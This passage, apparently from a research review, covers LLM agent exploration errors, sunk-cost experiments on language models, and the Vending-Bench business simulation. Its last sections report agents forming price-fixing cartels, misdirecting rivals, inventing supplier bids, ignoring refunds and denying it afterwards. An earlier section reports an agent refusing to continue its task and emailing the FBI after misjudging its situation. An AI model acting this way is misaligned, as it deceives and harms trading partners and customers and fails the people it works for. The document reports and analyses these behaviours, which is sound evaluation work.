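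The agent moves around a grid one cell at a time, looking for subtasks. It can tell which neighbouring cells are open, but it has to enter a cell to learn what is there. Some subtasks have prerequisites, so an agent that arrives too early must complete other subtasks and come back. The agent wins if it completes a final subtask before using up its moves, which are limited to three per open cell on the map. The subtasks have random names such as D7UX so that the model can't guess their order.

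Park and colleagues keep track of two things. One is the set of unvisited cells next to cells the agent has visited. The other is the set of ready subtasks, which the agent has found but not completed and whose prerequisites it has now met. These determine which cells count as targets and what kind of error a bad move is:

| Situation | Targets | An error counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No subtask is ready | Unvisited cells | Exploration error |
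| The final subtask is ready | Its cell | Exploitation error |
| Another subtask is ready and no unvisited cells remain | Cells of ready subtasks | Exploitation error |
| Another subtask is ready and unvisited cells remain | Both kinds of cell | Both errors |

A move that enters an unvisited cell or completes a ready subtask is progress and never an error. Any other move is an error if it brings the agent no closer to any target. When there is only one target, a move towards it is always acceptable. When there are several, an agent could wander between them indefinitely while always approaching one, so a move towards a target is an error if it raises the agent's stale score, S = c + e + n. The three parts cover only the moves since the last progress:

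- c = links − cells + 1, where "links" is the number of different connections between cells that the agent has used and "cells" is the number of different cells it has been in. This rises by one whenever the agent closes a new loop.
- e = the sum, over all links, of max(crossings − 2, 0).
- n = the sum, over all cells, of max(visits − 2, 0).

The allowance of two lets an agent walk down a dead end and come back without penalty.

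For a small example, take an invented corridor of five cells in a row. The agent has visited the middle three, A, B and C, but not the cell at either end, and no subtask is ready. It has just entered A for the first time. It then moves to B, C, B, A, B and C. Each move takes it closer to one of the unvisited ends, so only the stale score can reveal an error:

| Move | c | e | n | S | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
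| 1. A to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 2. B to C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 3. C to B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4. B to A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 5. A to B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 6. B to C | 0 | 2 | 1 | 3 | Yes |

On move 5 the agent crosses between A and B for the third time and enters B for the third time, which adds 1 to e and 1 to n. On move 6 it crosses between B and C for the third time. Both moves count as exploration errors. The rule is lenient, since the agent had already turned back twice, at C and at A, one step short of an unvisited cell before any move counted as an error.

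Park and colleagues calculate the exploration error rate by dividing the number of exploration errors by the number of moves made when exploring was an appropriate choice, which covers the first and last rows of the table of situations. The agent in the corridor made two errors in six such moves, a rate of 0.33. The exploitation error rate uses the same calculation for the last three rows, so the last row counts toward both rates.

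### Which errors predict failure, and what reduces them

Park and colleagues tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Exploration error, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in success between models (R² = 0.947), while exploitation error accounted for less than 1 per cent (R² = 0.006).

The design of the game explains some of this contrast. An agent can't complete a subtask that it hasn't found, and an agent that finds few subtasks has few chances to mishandle them. In a job where the options are obvious but hard to carry out, exploitation errors might matter more. Agents with the same success rate can also use different strategies. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both won every game, but in the second half Gemini kept entering new cells on its way to the goal, while Claude tended to stay in cells it knew, even when a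 route through new cells was at least as short.

One sentence of strategy advice in the prompt changed how often GPT-4.1 won. It won 63 per cent of its games with no advice, 80 per cent when told to prioritise exploration, 50 per cent when told to prioritise subtasks that were ready, and 72 per cent when told to balance the two. The exploration prompt cut exploration errors by about a fifth. These figures are rough because each prompt was tested on at most 54 games, and the best advice would probably be different on a map that needed less searching.

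Better record-keeping helped more. Park and colleagues added a simple program to the scaffold that listed the cells the agent had visited, the reachable cells it had not visited, and the subtasks that were ready. The agent could have worked all of this out from its own history. With the list, the success rate rose from 63 to 93 per cent for GPT-4.1 and from 52 to 89 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a small model. Exploration errors fell by more than 80 per cent for both. This suggests that the agents often seemed reluctant to explore because they had lost track of what remained unexplored.

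In *Explore or Confirm?*, Karim and Keon (2026) found something similar in simulated laboratory work. Their agents had a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best candidate, such as a protein variant. A high reading could reflect a good candidate or just noise, so an agent had to decide whether to test something new or repeat a promising test. Three of the five models used most of their measurements on repeats. Another model made the opposite mistake on one set of problems and trusted single readings. Giving the agents a list of untried candidates reduced the repeats, and with real protein data it helped two of the models choose much better candidates.

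Other agents stopped exploring too soon even with only two options to remember. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), an agent had 50 rounds in which to delegate work to either of two peers, one better than the other. In most of the 30 runs per model, the agent settled on one peer within the first few rounds, often the worse one, and stayed with it. A standard algorithm that gives extra weight to options with few trials mostly chose the better peer but still checked the other occasionally. In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple explore-then-exploit programs likewise beat language models on every task. One small model, asked to find the highest point of a hidden curve, often used most of its budget near the first peak it found.

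### What an agent remembers when it sets its own tasks

The agent that Nachkov and colleagues built from Qwen3-4B, described in the first section, had no list of goals to choose from and relied on its own notes to carry information between runs. The researchers used no comparison group and didn't count how often each behaviour occurred, so their experiment shows how such an agent can fail but not how often.

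The agent's choices depended heavily on the prompt. It explored its own file system only when the system prompt encouraged it to be curious, and then it often got stuck in a loop, rereading the same files. It still had to recognise when it had learned what it could from a file.

The agent repeated tasks partly because it kept notes that recorded a result but not the task that produced it. When Nachkov and colleagues asked for more novel tasks, the agent adjusted its choices in the next run but didn't write the request down, so the effect soon disappeared. Someone who corrected a fundraising agent's strategy in this way would have to repeat the correction every few runs, unless the scaffold saved it automatically.

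Nachkov and colleagues suspect that the model chose tasks poorly because nobody had trained it to choose them. Training on assigned tasks may even make exploration worse. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) placed agents in three text-based environments without giving them a task and measured how many preset checkpoints they discovered. On average, Qwen3-4B discovered 28.5 per cent before reinforcement learning on assigned tasks and 18.8 per cent afterwards.

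### What a fixed map leaves out

The experimenters fixed the map in almost all of these tests. Park and colleagues' grid always contains the final subtask, so an agent that keeps entering new cells will find it if it has enough moves. A program can list every reachable cell the agent hasn't visited, but nobody can list every possible fundraising strategy. An agent with a week to raise money has to judge which strategies are worth a day's work before it has tried any of them.

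That judgment relies on general knowledge, and Park and colleagues gave the subtasks random names so that models couldn't use it. When they instead turned the subtasks into steps of a pasta recipe, GPT-4.1's success rate rose from 15 to 45 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite stayed at 25 per cent and made more exploration errors, perhaps because it relied on expectations about where things would be. These results are tentative because each condition had only 20 games, but they suggest that a model's score on an abstract map may not predict how it searches in a familiar setting.

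Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026), in *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, used a less predictable map. Their agents had to collect keys and reach a door on a grid with hidden rules, unreliable observations and conditions that changed during the game. No model won more than half its games, and GPT-5.2's success rate fell from 48 per cent on the smallest grid to 26 per cent on the largest. Some agents committed too early to a first guess about the hidden rules. The researchers also scored the agents on points and number of steps, without telling them to do well on either. GPT-5 mini used the fewest steps in the games it won, although it didn't win the most games. The researchers had still decided in advance that more points and fewer steps were better, so an agent could only guess at a measure that already existed.

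These tests therefore measure how well an agent searches more directly than how well it judges what is worth seeking. An agent choosing a charity to raise money for, as agents do in a later section, could keep both error rates at zero by investigating every candidate without repeating a step, and still choose one that its user thinks is a poor cause.

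## Experiments on whether models keep funding a failing choice

In the fishing-net game, most models held on to a goal too long, but the game couldn't show why. A player may keep filling a crab net because of the crab already in it, which is escalation of commitment, or because it misjudges how quickly fish would fill a new net. To tell these causes apart, an experimenter has to keep the prospects the same and change only the history, such as how much someone has already spent or who made the original decision. Psychologists have done this with people since the 1970s, and researchers have recently given versions of their experiments to language models.

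### Staw's investment experiment

Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, asked 240 business students to play a financial executive at a company with falling profits. The company had two divisions, Consumer Products and Industrial Products. The experiment had two stages:

1. The student read ten years of sales and earnings for both divisions and gave $10 million of research money to one of them.
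2. The story then jumped five years. New figures showed that the chosen division had either recovered or declined further, while the other had done the opposite. The student now had $20 million to divide between the two in any proportion.

These students each saw a randomly chosen outcome. Other students skipped the first stage and saw the same kind of figures, but learned that another executive had made the original choice, so they were not responsible for it.

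Students who had made the first choice themselves gave their division 64.8 per cent of the new money (about $13 million) after it failed and 46.0 per cent (about $9 million) after it succeeded. They also gave it more than students who had inherited the decision did after a failure, but the two groups did not differ after a success.

Staw's explanation was self-justification, in which people responsible for a bad result invest more in the hope of proving that their first choice was sound. In *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (1981), he added that investing more can often recover a loss, which makes it easy to fall into a cycle of spending.

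Later attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. *Escalation Bias* (Armstrong, Coviello and Safranek, 1993) used Staw's figures but described the money as spending on advertising or product design. All 365 participants made the first choice themselves. Averaged over seven comparisons, they gave their division 54.1 per cent of the money after failure and 55.2 per cent after success. *Escalation of Commitment Is Independent of Numeracy and Cognitive Reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021) returned to the research scenario, also with 365 participants, and found that responsibility had no effect. Participants gave more to the division that was doing better. This version left out a step in which Staw's responsible students explained their first choice in writing, and that step may have strengthened their commitment to it. A preregistered study, *A Replication and Extension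 of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025), found partial support for Staw's result.

Armstrong and colleagues also pointed out that Staw's task has no correct answer. The sensible way to split the $20 million is by how much each division would earn from additional money, which can't be determined from past earnings. In the figures they reprinted, the declining division's annual loss grew from $1.12 million to $4.16 million over five years, while the recovering division went from roughly breaking even to a profit of $1.28 million. A reader could conclude that the declining division can't be saved, or that it needs the research more. So the experiment can show that responsibility changes people's choices, but not that any particular split is wrong.

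Other experiments do have a correct answer. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to exchange it for a dominant one, which was at least as good in every respect and better in some. 23 per cent kept the lottery they had earned. The general tendency to value things more once one owns them accounted for only about a third of the effect. So there is good evidence that some people honour sunk costs, but Staw's scenario produces the effect less reliably than its fame suggests.

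### The same experiment with a language model

Language models learn from text written by people, so they might reproduce this tendency. Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025) tested this in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* with 6,500 trials of o4-mini, an OpenAI model released in April 2025. In the first of their four studies, the model played Staw's executive in 2,000 trials, 500 for each combination of responsibility and outcome. When the model was responsible, the prompt added that senior management was watching its performance and that its job depended on sound judgment. Staw had used a milder method, having students write their names on the case materials.

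The table gives the share of the $20 million that went to the division chosen in the first stage:

| | After failure (%) | After success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Staw's students, responsible | 64.8 | 46.0 |
| Armstrong and colleagues' participants, responsible | 54.1 | 55.2 |
| o4-mini, responsible | 23.3 | 72.1 |
| o4-mini, not responsible | 25.9 | 71.0 |

The responsible model gave its division an average of $4.65 million after failure and $14.41 million after success. It never gave the division more than $8 million in the 500 trials with a failure. The most direct test of escalation is to compare the two failure conditions, because they differ only in responsibility. The model gave the division about half a million dollars less when it had made the bad choice itself than when a predecessor had made it, which is the opposite of what Staw found.

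Barkett and colleagues call this "rational divestment". The results show that o4-mini didn't escalate in this setting, but it's less clear whether its choices were rational, for the reason Armstrong and colleagues gave. The model put most of the money wherever recent earnings were better, and the case materials don't show whether that is the best use of it. The model may also have learned about this much-cited experiment in training, since the prompts kept Staw's scenario and his dates, 1967 and 1972. The contrast with people is weaker than the comparison with Staw suggests, because Białek and colleagues' participants favoured the more successful division too.

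### What counts as rational advice

In the second study, the model was an adviser. A vice-president had made the first investment alone and now asked the model's opinion of a plan for the next $20 million. The plan was either to reinvest in the same division or to shift to the other one. Each row of the table covers 500 trials:

| Result of the first investment | Vice-president's plan | Model supported the plan (%) |
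|---|---|---|
| Failure | Reinvest in the same division | 0.0 |
| Failure | Shift to the other division | 12.6 |
| Success | Reinvest in the same division | 5.6 |
| Success | Shift to the other division | 85.8 |

In the first row, the model never endorsed putting more money into a failed choice, but it also rejected most plans to move the money elsewhere. After a failure, it turned down 937 of the 1,000 plans it saw, so its refusal to reinvest may have had little to do with recognising escalation. The prompts for failures also described senior management as concerned about earlier results and watching the decision closely, which may have made the model reluctant to approve anything.

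The results after a success are stranger because they conflict. Barkett and colleagues label every shift to the other division "rational", even when the first investment has worked. In those cases, the model supported leaving the successful division 85.8 per cent of the time and staying with it only 5.6 per cent. But when it made the decision itself in the first study, it gave the successful division 72 per cent of the money. At least one of these results must poorly reflect how the model judges investments.

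A mix-up between the success and failure labels would explain some of this pattern, but it would also mean that the model rejected every plan to reinvest in a success. The wording of the plans may have mattered, for example if the model rejected them because they concentrated so much money in one division.

Barkett and colleagues' overall figure, that the model "supported escalation" in 26 per cent of trials, is also misleading because it counts agreement with either plan. The model supported reinvestment in 28 of the 1,000 trials that proposed it (2.8 per cent), and all 28 followed a success, so none involved putting more money into a failing division.

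### Two agents deciding together

In the third study, two agents running on o4-mini exchanged three rounds of messages about how to divide the money after a failed first investment. In one version, they were peers who decided jointly. In the other, one agent was the vice-president and the second could only advise. Barkett and colleagues report escalation in 249 of 251 trials with peers (99.2 per cent) and 115 of 249 with a vice-president (46.2 per cent).

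Developers often add a second agent to catch the first one's mistakes. If these figures are right, agents that have to agree might instead reinforce whatever either of them proposes first. The results would also differ greatly from those of the first study, in which a single responsible agent never gave the failing division even half of the money.

However, these numbers are hard to trust. Barkett and colleagues don't define what counted as escalation in this study. They report that the average share of money that went to Consumer Products was 0.992 for peers and 0.462 for the hierarchical pairs, which are exactly the escalation rates written as decimals. Those averages would give an overall share of about 0.73, but the paper reports 0.487. The division-by-division figures therefore appear to be copies of the escalation rates, so readers can't use them to check how much money went to the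 failing choice.

The paper's expected counts also don't match its totals. It gives about 68 as the number of escalations expected in each group if hierarchy made no difference, but its totals imply about 182, with 68 being the expected number of trials *without* escalation. This may be only a slip in the text, but if the labels were also reversed in the analysis, the peers would have escalated in just 2 of 251 trials. The paper's discussion adds to the doubt by describing the first three studies together as showing rational decision-making.

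Even with correct labels, the study compares peers with hierarchical pairs only after failures, and it has no trials in which a predecessor made the first choice. It therefore can't show whether the pairs were responding to their earlier commitment or just converging on one division. Testing this would require Staw's full design, with the same measure for pairs and single agents.

### An executive with a personal stake

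In the fourth study, a long prompt cast the model as a vice-president of finance who had championed one division for more than 20 years. The division was now declining and its rival was gaining. The character's stock options and reputation depended on the declining division. The character was also insecure at work, going through a divorce, and paying a child's college fees. The model then had to divide $50 million between the divisions.

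Across 2,000 trials, the model gave the declining division an average of 68.95 per cent of the money, or about $34.5 million. It gave that division at least 60 per cent in 97.45 per cent of trials. Barkett and colleagues compared the average with an even split and concluded that attachment to an identity had caused the escalation.

An even split is a poor comparison, because there is no evidence that the model would have divided the money equally without the personal details. The study lacked control trials with the same financial figures and an executive who had no history with either division, so the result could come from the personal pressures, the figures or some other part of the prompt.

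The prompt also gave the character a financial reason to support the declining division. More funding may be sensible for someone whose options lose value if that division fails, even if it is bad for the company. Armstrong and colleagues made the same point about human managers, who may continue a poor project to protect their own records. The model may therefore have been playing a self-interested executive convincingly rather than giving too much weight to past investment.

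The answers are also oddly distributed. The lower quartile and the median were both 64.61 per cent, and the upper quartile and the maximum were both 83.60, so at least half the trials produced one of these two exact percentages. The model may have calculated them from numbers in the prompt. Because the same few answers recur, the 2,000 trials provide much less information than 2,000 different people would.

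The study still suggests that a developer who describes an agent as the proud founder of a shop, or tells it that its future depends on a particular product, may be giving it reasons to keep that product. The prompt combined many pressures at once, so it is unclear whether a few ordinary lines of this kind would have a similar effect.

### A test with almost no sunk-cost effect

Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, used a simpler comparison. Each prompt described a project and asked whether to continue it, but only some included a sentence about money already invested. A model that honoured sunk costs would choose to continue more often when the prompt included that sentence, so Bose measured the difference between the two rates.

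Bose ran the test on gpt-oss-120B, an openly available OpenAI model, in 12 conditions. These varied three things:

- whether the prompt named the psychological effect under study
- whether it used a textbook scenario or an invented project that the model was less likely to have seen in training
- whether it gave the model an agreeable personality, a sceptical one or none

The difference was exactly zero in nine conditions. In the other three it was at most 1.9 percentage points, or three responses in 160, and the two largest differences were in the opposite direction from a sunk-cost effect. Bose puts the effect in people at about 35 points, but that figure summarizes varied studies that didn't use these prompts.

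Naming the sunk-cost effect in the prompt made no difference here, but a similar label did in another of Bose's experiments, where scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer about the length of a line. gpt-oss-120B followed them in 83.3 per cent of trials when the prompt said that this was a replication of a famous conformity study, and never did so without that label. So the model will sometimes act out a well-known human bias when the prompt names it.

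One model and one scenario of each kind are a narrow basis for a general claim. However, Bose also cites a study by Pagliaro that found weak or negligible sunk-cost effects in eight models. That result and Barkett and colleagues' first study make it fairly unlikely that models simply copy the human bias whenever a prompt mentions past spending.

The prompts made the decision easy, though, because they included statements that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The many exact zeros suggest that the model nearly always chose to abandon, with or without the sentence about past investment. Only a strong preference for continuing would have overcome such clear advice. A closer decision, in which the figures slightly favoured stopping, would be more likely to reveal a weak bias.

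A model could also pass Bose's test or Staw's by abandoning everything. Neither includes a project that looks bad at first but deserves more time, so neither can detect premature abandonment. In the first section's fundraising example, an agent that quit after one empty hour would show no sunk-cost effect but would still lose money by leaving too early. A full test would mix projects worth continuing with projects worth dropping, and score both quitting too early and continuing too long as errors.

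### Discovering that a strategy is failing

These experiments skip what would normally be an agent's hardest work. The prompt includes the results so far, an alternative, and a statement that it is time to decide. Bose's prompts even compare the two options. An agent with an open-ended goal has to do all of this itself, and it can fail at any of these steps even if it gives no weight to past effort.

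Before an agent can decide to switch strategies, it has to stop and review the current one. Nothing in the basic agent loop requires this, and the record of recent steps usually suggests another step of the same kind. Suppose the fundraising agent from the first section applies the decision rule perfectly but reviews its strategy only every ten hours. After ten hours without a donation, it would switch, but it would have spent five more hours on outreach than it should have and lost about $25 in expected income. To an observer, this would look the same as escalation.

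The agent also has to recognise that its strategy is failing. In Staw's experiment, two columns of earnings show which division is doing better, but a fundraising agent may have 40 unanswered emails, a rising number of page visits and a supporter who promised to donate later. It can conclude that the strategy is failing or about to work, depending on which of these it treats as progress. Its own earlier notes describing the approach as promising may influence that judgment more than one sentence about past investment would.

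The agent also needs a better alternative. When an experiment presents two divisions to fund, giving less to one means giving more to the other. But an agent that hasn't thought of another way to raise money has nothing to compare its current strategy with, so continuing can seem reasonable even when the results are poor.

The fishing-net game, in which most models held on too long, comes closer to these conditions because the player had to work out when switching would be worthwhile. The contrast with the results from Bose and Barkett and colleagues fits the explanation that having to work out the comparison made the difference, but it doesn't prove it, because different models played the fishing-net game.

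Some evidence from longer tasks also points to causes of persistence other than sunk costs. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied agents in structured environments where every action had a known effect. Agents that judged each step by how good it looked at the time made short-sighted early commitments, whose consequences grew over the run and were hard to undo. A small model, LLaMA-8B, using a planning method called FLARE, often did better than the much stronger GPT-4o reasoning one step at a time. This suggests that an agent can get stuck with a bad strategy because of how it evaluates its actions, even if it otherwise reasons well.

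Agents can also overlook failures in their own records. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of agent failures, describes tests in which software agents repeated failed tool calls more often as their sessions grew longer. They also reread files they had already processed. An agent needs better records if it repeats a failed action because it overlooked the earlier result, but it needs a different decision rule if it remembers the failure and continues because of the effort already spent.

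Researchers could separate these causes by copying a long run at the point where a strategy had begun to fail. One copy would continue with its full history. A second would receive the same facts and resources in a handover note that attributed the work to a different agent. If the first copy persisted more than the second, its history would be the likely cause, although the length of the record could matter as much as who had done the work. A third copy, with an equally long history attributed to another agent, would help separate those two effects. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) uses a single-prompt version of the first comparison, in which the model is told that either it or someone else made a decision that now looks mistaken, and then rates how strongly it intends to change that decision.

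## Vending-Bench, a simulated business scored in dollars

In Vending-Bench, an agent runs a business over months of simulated time. Unlike the model in the previous section's experiments, which received its results and was told that a decision was due, the agent has to collect its own sales figures, notice when something is wrong and work out what to do about it. Andon Labs, which made the test, has AI agents run simulated businesses and real ones, including the shop in the next section. The goal is profit, so the score is easy to read, but the agent has to choose its products, suppliers and prices, and decide how honestly to trade.

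### How the simulation works

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, an agent manages one outdoor vending machine in San Francisco for a simulated year. It starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the location. If it fails to pay for more than 10 days in a row, the run ends early. The score is the agent's final bank balance, averaged over five runs per model. The work goes in a cycle:

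1. The agent searches the internet for wholesalers and emails them to ask about products and prices. New emails reach its inbox overnight.
2. It bargains, orders and pays.
3. The goods arrive at a storage room. The agent moves them into the machine and sets prices.
4. Customers buy. Card payments reach the bank account within a day, but the agent has to collect cash from the machine.
5. The agent reviews its sales and orders again.

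*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) describes the formula that determines how much customers buy in the first version of the benchmark. For each product, a language model sets a reference price, normal daily sales at that price, and how quickly sales fall as the price rises (the price elasticity). The program multiplies normal sales by factors for the agent's price, the day of the week, the month, the weather and the range of products on offer. A good range raises sales, but too many options can cut them by up to half. The program then adds random noise. Sales in Vending-Bench 2 also depend on price, weekday, season and weather.

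Once the price is roughly right, the agent gains far more from finding cheaper supplies than from adjusting the price further. Suppose it sells 10 drinks a day at a reference price of $2 each, and sales fall by 1.5 per cent for each 1 per cent increase in price. If it buys the drinks for $1 each, it makes a profit of $10 a day. Raising the price to $2.20 cuts sales to 8.5 a day and raises the daily profit only to $10.20. Finding a supplier who charges 50 cents raises the daily profit to $15 at the same $2 price.

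A simulated year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, an online summary, adds that the agent can see 69,000 tokens of context and pays $100 from its balance for every million tokens it writes. The price is worth checking before rebuilding the test, because Andon Labs puts the output of a run at 60 to 100 million tokens, which would cost the agent $6,000 to $10,000.

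### From the first version to the second

Andon Labs made the second version harder after running real vending machines:

| | First version, February 2025 | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 2,000 messages | One simulated year |
| Score | Cash plus unsold stock at its wholesale price | Bank balance only |
| Suppliers | Simulated replies using data on real wholesalers | Some overcharge or switch the goods; even trusted ones can close |
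| Deliveries | A few days after the order | Sometimes late |
| Customers | Buy or don't buy | Can also demand refunds |
| Planning tools | Notes and two searchable databases | Better notes, plus reminders |

The change in scoring affects strategy. In the first version, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the leading model at the time, kept building up stock in its most successful run, ordering new products when the machine ran low even though it already had some in storage. Unsold stock is worth nothing in Vending-Bench 2, so a good agent has to stop ordering near the end of the year, sell what it has and collect the cash from the machine.

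### How agents broke down in the first version

Claude 3.5 Sonnet had an average net worth of $2,218 at the end of its five runs, compared with $844 for the only human player, who played for five hours without preparation. But every model had runs that collapsed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run ended with $476, and in at least one run it sold nothing.

The collapses usually began with a small misunderstanding about time. A supplier's email gave the expected delivery date, and the agent assumed the goods had arrived by that morning, although they could come later in the day. It then told a sub-agent, a second program that did the physical work, to stock the machine. The sub-agent reported an error because the goods weren't in storage. The agent could have checked again a few hours later, but many treated the error as a crisis.

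In Sonnet's shortest run, the agent also misremembered the rules and concluded that 10 days without sales would end the business. It announced that the business was closing. The simulation kept charging the $2 fee, so the agent emailed the FBI to report an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime". The scaffold prompted it to continue its mission, but it refused, saying the business no longer existed. By its own count, it had lost $24 and still had $476.

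Other agents reached different wrong conclusions from similar evidence. In another Sonnet run, the agent failed to stock the machine properly, wrongly blamed the location for its poor sales and began researching permits for a new site. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and decided that the supplier had cheated it. It sent demands every day, shortening its deadline from 30 days to one second. The Sonnet agent changed strategy unnecessarily and Haiku escalated a failing one, but checking the stock again would have exposed both mistakes. In its worst run, o3-mini wrote its tool calls as ordinary sentences for about 1,300 messages, so none of them ran.

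Running out of memory doesn't seem to explain these failures. The agents could see only their last 30,000 tokens, but Sonnet's sales stopped an average of 51 days after that limit started cutting off older messages. Across nine models, the correlation between the day the memory filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. Backlund and Petersson also tested GPT-4o mini with different memory sizes, and it did worse with more memory. When they removed its daily fee, it didn't sell more and often waited for the next day.

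### Products, suppliers and prices

Andon Labs found that the best models in Vending-Bench 2 usually keep using their tools at the same rate all year and buy at good prices, either by bargaining persistently or by finding better suppliers.

Weaker models often trusted suppliers too much. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* reports that GPT-5.1 paid $2.40 for cans of soda and $6 for energy drinks. The model also paid one supplier before receiving the order details, then found the supplier had gone out of business. Claude Opus 5.5, a later model, paid $1.35 for soda in one run. At a sale price of $3, it would make $1.65 on each can, compared with 60 cents for GPT-5.1.

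An agent can look for a better supplier while still buying from its current one. Emails cost little, and a stocked machine keeps selling while the agent waits for replies. Suppose an agent sells 20 cans a day and could save 60 cents on each by switching. Switching on day 30 would save about $4,000 over the rest of the year, compared with $420 on day 330. The agent should therefore compare suppliers early, and it needs a second one anyway in case the first closes.

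How much evidence the agent needs before leaving a supplier depends on what went wrong. One late delivery is weak evidence of dishonesty, because honest suppliers can also deliver late. Receiving goods other than those agreed on is a much better reason to leave. A high opening price is weak evidence because even honest suppliers try to get the most they can, but a supplier who still charges $2.40 after several rounds of bargaining probably won't come down to $1.35.

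The final balance doesn't show which of these choices an agent got right. An agent that buys well but leaves the machine empty can finish with the same amount as one that overpays but keeps it stocked. *AutoVend* (2026), which introduces a test with several vending sites, raises this objection to scoring a business only by its final result. It cites newer tests that also trace gains and losses to particular actions.

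### What a good strategy could earn

Andon Labs estimates that a good strategy would earn $206 a day for 302 days, or about $63,000 including the starting $500. The other 63 days of the year presumably go to finding suppliers and learning what sells. When Andon Labs published the estimate, the best model averaged less than a tenth of it. The estimate is a calculation rather than a human player's score, though Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page presents it as what a strong human strategy would earn.

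The daily figure looks high compared with the first version, in which the human player, a beginner with only five hours to play, gained about $5 a day. If the machine still has 12 slots, as it did then, each slot has to earn about $17 a day. The top seller in Sonnet's best run was Red Bull, which sold 6 or 7 cans a day and cost the agent $1.95 a can. To earn $17 a day from Red Bull, the agent would have to charge about $4.60 a can, or $3.60 if it could halve the cost, without losing any sales.

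A player could still reach $206 a day by selling something more valuable than soft drinks. The demand formula sets a reference price for whatever the agent stocks, so a large or expensive item could earn several times as much per sale. The $206 estimate depends on finding such items and buying them cheaply.

The total depends less on how long the player takes to learn than on the daily profit. Starting the good strategy 60 days later would lower the total by about $12,000, while halving the daily profit would lower it by $31,000. Counting no earnings from the first 63 days is cautious, although the player does need that time to build up capital. If the goods cost as much as the profit they bring, the starting $500 buys less than three days of stock.

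The score has no upper limit, so a model could earn more than $63,000. The figure is more useful as a sign that the models have room to improve than as a threshold for good judgment.

### Scores from November 2025 to September 2026

The best average score nearly tripled in ten months. The newest results come from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), which gave each of those three models six runs instead of five:

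| Model | Results available | Average final balance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | $5,478 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | $8,018 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By May 2026 | $10,937 |
| Claude Opus 5 | By August 2026 | $11,182 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | September 2026 | $14,428 |
| Grok 4.7 | September 2026 | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | $9,235 |

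Andon Labs gives margins of roughly $1,000 to $2,000 for most of the leading scores, so the gap between Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 means little with so few runs. The overall rise is much larger than those margins. A straight line through the record scores rises by $822 a month. At that rate, the best model would take almost five more years to reach $63,000, although progress may not continue at the same pace.

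Models that do better on general tests don't always earn more. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 59 and GPT-6 Astra about 57 on an index of many benchmarks, but Astra earned 68 per cent more from its vending machine. The index also covers models released after Andon Labs' September results, including GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, so a newer model may since have beaten the record.

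The leaderboard does not subtract the fees paid to the model's provider, which are $810 for a simulated year with Astra and $104 with GPT-6 Sol. A real owner would have to subtract them from the profit, which would leave $14,705 with Astra and $14,324 with Sol. Astra's lead would shrink from $1,087 to $381.

### Competition in the Arena

Vending-Bench Arena puts several agents at the same location, each with its own machine. They can email and trade with one another, but each gets its own score. Competition usually pushes prices down. In four games against one another, GPT-6 Sol averaged $10,530 (27 per cent less than it had made alone), Grok 4.7 averaged $7,930 (25 per cent less) and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged $8,094 (12 per cent less).

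The agents can avoid that loss by agreeing to keep prices high, but each can then earn more by breaking the agreement. Suppose two machines each sell 10 bottles of water a day at $3, and each bottle costs $1, so each agent earns $20 a day. If one agent cuts its price to $2.50 and takes 16 of the 20 sales, it earns $24 and its rival earns $8. A price war at $1.50 would leave each with $5. An agent that cares only about its balance has a reason to propose a cartel, and a reason to cheat if its rival will be slow to respond.

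Claude models have done both. In February 2026, Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had organised a cartel that raised the price of water to $3. The model also directed rivals to expensive suppliers and months later denied it. In a game that summer, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 emailed one another under pseudonyms. According to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it. Opus 5's average balance of $11,182, which the article attributes to this contest, is its score when playing alone. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that Opus 5 broke truces, invented supplier bids and ignored refunds. Andon Labs later reported that Opus 5 had proposed or joined a cartel in all six of its Arena games.

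Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the model "shows no new concerning alignment properties". The two findings can both be true because Opus 4.6 was already forming cartels in February.

### What a profit goal permits

The agent in Vending-Bench 2 is told in its prompt that it will be "judged solely on" its bank account balance. A dollar saved by deceiving a supplier therefore counts as much as a dollar earned by choosing better products. An owner who asks for profit usually assumes the agent will obey the law and pay what it owes, but the score doesn't account for either.

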